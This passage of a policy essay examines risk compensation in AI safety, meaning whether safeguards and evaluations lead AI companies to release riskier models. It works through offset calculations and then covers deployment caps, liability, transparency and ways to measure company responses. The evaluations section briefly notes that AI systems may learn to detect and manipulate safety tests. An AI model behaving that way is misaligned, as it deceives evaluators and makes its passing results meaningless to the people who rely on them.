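If all nine combinations are equally likely, the average offset is 101 percent, which makes the safeguard look very slightly harmful. It looks mildly useful in the middle of the table, but the worst cases raise the average. The combinations probably aren't equally likely, though, because a company should be less willing to release a model it knows is very dangerous. If the low probability goes with the high risk and the high probability with the low risk, only the three cells on that diagonal apply, and their average is 57 percent. So it is worth finding out whether the company knows how dangerous the new model is, and this may help more than refining either number separately.

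The calculation also leaves out any benefits of the new model. London Economics describes comfort taking as a positive outcome when a family couldn't previously afford to keep its home warm. The same may be true of a release that speeds up medical research. An official who finds an offset of 80 percent still has to ask what people got in exchange for the lost safety, and whether the benefits go to the people who face the risk.

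### Making released systems safer

Trammell concludes with advice for people who care only about the chance of survival. He would rather see much safer versions of systems that a company will deploy anyway, without a similar safety gain for a more powerful system that the company considers too dangerous to release. In the example, a safeguard that worked only on the current model would give the company little reason to release the next one. If p fell to 0.05 as a result, the offset would be 10 percent.

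He also sees reasons to do the opposite. Companies may already be working hard on the systems they are about to sell, so outside help could crowd out their own efforts. Work on systems still years from release is less likely to do so. And if the worst dangers appear only in very capable models, someone has to work on those models eventually.

Safety research may help most at reckless companies, as Modeling Cooperation pointed out, but it is hard to get them to use it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that without regulation, cautious companies will adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and take the lead. Its author thinks the link between caution and slowness may be the weakest part of the argument, and accepts that the leading companies still have similar capabilities. A safeguard that takes little time or money would avoid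 most of this problem, and a legal requirement to use it would avoid more.

### Evaluations that reveal danger

An evaluation that uncovers a real danger can increase restraint. Suppose testers in the example show how easily criminals could misuse the unreleased model, and this cuts the probability of release from 0.4 to 0.2. The expected yearly risk then falls from 0.9 to 0.7 percent. This is twice the reduction from the safeguard once the company's reaction is counted, even though the evaluation didn't make any system safer.

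One of Trammell's commenters argued that much technical safety work also informs people about risk. Trammell replied that, if so, risk compensation is mainly a reason to make sure this work keeps informing them. The classifiers that let Anthropic release Claude Fable 5 were a different kind of work, so a funder should estimate their offset separately.

Evaluations can also give false reassurance. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which would make a good result less meaningful just as models become more dangerous. A funder can limit the damage by requiring testers to publish their results whatever they find, and to state beforehand what a pass would not establish. However, some companies will refuse to give access on those terms.

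### Pairing a safeguard with a cap

A cap on capability or deployment can keep a company from offsetting a safety gain by taking more risk. If officials in the example restricted the new model to vetted customers, and this lowered the risk after release from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, the offset would fall from 80 to 24 percent. The company could still earn money from the model, so it would have less reason to fight this rule than to fight a complete ban.

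Industry-wide caps have gained support. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow that growth deliberately. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree.

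A cap has other drawbacks. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms. In their own model, a pause doesn't remove the danger from systems already too capable for the available safety methods, so a late cap leaves that danger in place until safety research catches up. People also lose whatever benefits the faster systems would have brought. Even so, a cap tied to a particular release is much easier to arrange than a worldwide limit, and it may be the most useful thing an official can request when a company presents a new safeguard.

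### Openness about internal capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh found that openness about unreleased models can make restraint easier to sustain. Anthropic now publishes risk reports on its models, with some redactions, and aims to have outsiders review them. Such reports also help in estimating the offset, because an outsider first needs to know whether the company is holding anything back.

The information could also lead a company that learns it is behind to hurry, as some players seemed to do in the racing experiment, and details of how a rival trained its model could help it catch up. An outside evaluator could reduce both problems by confirming only that no company had exceeded an agreed limit. But the companies would have to trust the evaluator, and the public would learn little.

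### Leaving liability with the developer

In the example, releasing the new model adds 1.0 percentage point to the yearly risk. If a disaster would do $50 billion of damage, the release has an expected cost of $500 million a year. A company that expects to earn $300 million a year from the release would turn it down if it had to pay for all the damage. If the company could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected cost would be $200 million a year, and it would release the model.

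Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find a slower pace easier to sustain if they also took account of some of society's losses. Liability is one way to make them do so, and it doesn't require officials to predict which precaution a company will drop. But it is least effective against the largest disasters, which no company could pay for and which might leave nobody to sue. An official asked to limit a company's liability because of a new safeguard should therefore include the limit in the estimate, since it could raise p by itself.

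### Keeping quiet about safety gains

If people take more risk because they feel safer, one might hide the improvement or understate it. Trammell advises favoring work that people think is less effective than it is, and he mentions improving safety in secret as the extreme case. He adds that this will rarely work, because a company can't use a technique it doesn't know about.

Understating how good a safeguard is can still reduce risk more than openness does. Suppose that playing down the safeguard in the example halves the chance that the company adopts it but prevents any reaction. The expected risk then falls by 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.1 if everyone knows how good the safeguard is. With the limited release, though, openness reduces the risk by 0.38 points. Understatement is better only when the offset is above 50 percent and nobody can bring it down by other means.

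It also means misleading people about a danger they face. Public health experts have long argued about this over tobacco. *Tobacco harm reduction*, by supporters of safer products, defends smokers' right to accurate information about less harmful alternatives. It answers the objection that this information would attract new users by arguing that, if smokeless tobacco is 50 to 100 times less hazardous than smoking, it would need 50 to 100 times as many users to do the same harm. Kozlowski and Abrams (2016), in *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health*, likewise call for updated messages about product risks.

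An AI company's decisions can endanger people who never chose to use its product, so the argument from a user's right to choose is weaker than it is for tobacco. But those people have an even stronger claim to the truth, because they need it to judge what companies and governments are doing. If researchers understate how well a safeguard works and the truth comes out, people may not believe their next warning. Officials who underestimate the safeguard may also spend money on something worse.

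Correcting exaggerated claims has none of these drawbacks. Another commenter on Trammell's post suggested telling people when a project has reduced risk by much less than they think. This should discourage unjustified risk-taking, and the company can still adopt the safeguard for the protection it does provide.

### Common errors

Behaviour need not cancel a safety gain. In a 1949 passage reprinted by Science Serving Society, the statistician R. J. Smeed expected drivers to respond to better roads by going faster, but saw no reason why the number of accidents should always return to exactly its previous level. Assuming that behaviour will always cancel the gain also leads to absurd advice. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching* observes that a cure for lung cancer would lead more people to smoke, so anyone who rejects every measure that encourages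 use would have to reject the cure.

The opposite error is to assume that nobody will react. Trammell repeats a well-known thought experiment in which the government bans seat belts and fits every steering wheel with a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. Everyone would drive more carefully, so behaviour must respond to safety to some extent. Even a simple safety measure can backfire. Science Serving Society describes a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings. People were about twice as likely to be hit when using a painted crossing, probably because they felt safer there but drivers took no more care.

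A third error is to treat every release that follows a safety advance as a result of it. Suppose the company in the example would have released the new model with a probability of 0.1 even without the safeguard, and that doing so would have raised its total risk to 3.0 percent a year. The expected risk without the safeguard is then 1.2 percent, not 1.0. With the safeguard and unchanged behaviour it is 0.6 percent, and with the reaction 0.9 percent, as before. The offset is therefore 50 percent instead of 80, although only the assumption about what the company would have done without the safeguard has changed.

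### Measuring the response

The best way to learn what a company would have done without a safeguard is to ask before the safeguard exists. The company could write down what it plans to release over the next year, to whom, and what it will do if the safeguard fails its tests. It could give a dated copy to an auditor if it doesn't want competitors to see it. When the safeguard is ready, the auditor can compare the company's actions with the plan.

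Existing safety frameworks change too often for this purpose. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some companies have revised their frameworks when a model crossed a risk threshold or a regulation took effect. The new versions can also be harder to test against. Semafor reported that Anthropic's earlier policy had a binary trigger for stopping training, while the newer one allows more flexible responses. With a binary trigger, an outsider can see which safeguard made the difference.

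Anthropic says its policy is less specific because AI is changing too fast for the company to know in advance exactly which tests will matter. That is a good argument against a binding commitment, but a weaker one against a recorded prediction. The company already publishes safety goals that it doesn't treat as firm commitments, and it promises to grade itself on them. It could add its release plans to those goals and explain any changes.

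Forecasters can help where a company won't cooperate. Before a safeguard's test results are known, they could estimate the probability of a release by a certain date if the safeguard passes, and the probability if it fails. The difference between the two is an estimate of p. This estimate will be too high if the company has already set a release date and puts more staff on the safeguard to meet that date, because the date would then cause both the pass and the release.

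There are too few frontier developers for good statistics, but they have many customers. A company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its business customers first, then compare how much work the two halves hand over to the model, how sensitive that work is, and how carefully people check it. Random selection matters because cautious customers may be the first to ask for a safeguard. The study should run for at least a year. London Economics found no evidence on how comfort taking changes over time, and a month-long study of AI would leave the same gap.

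Laboratory experiments can measure the safety gain and the reaction to it in the same people. In a 1976 study that Science Serving Society describes, drivers in a stationary car chose the last moment they would cross in front of an approaching car. When the experimenters made their car accelerate faster, the drivers gained 0.50 seconds of safety margin but used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, an offset of 74 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the maximum risk the same within each of their racing games. A new version could lower it halfway through for some pairs and tell only half of those players. This would separate the effect of a safer technology from the effect of hearing about it.

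Governments could keep similar records. Before a round of model evaluations, officials could note which rules they intend to propose and how long they expect future reviews to take, so that researchers could see what changed after the models passed.
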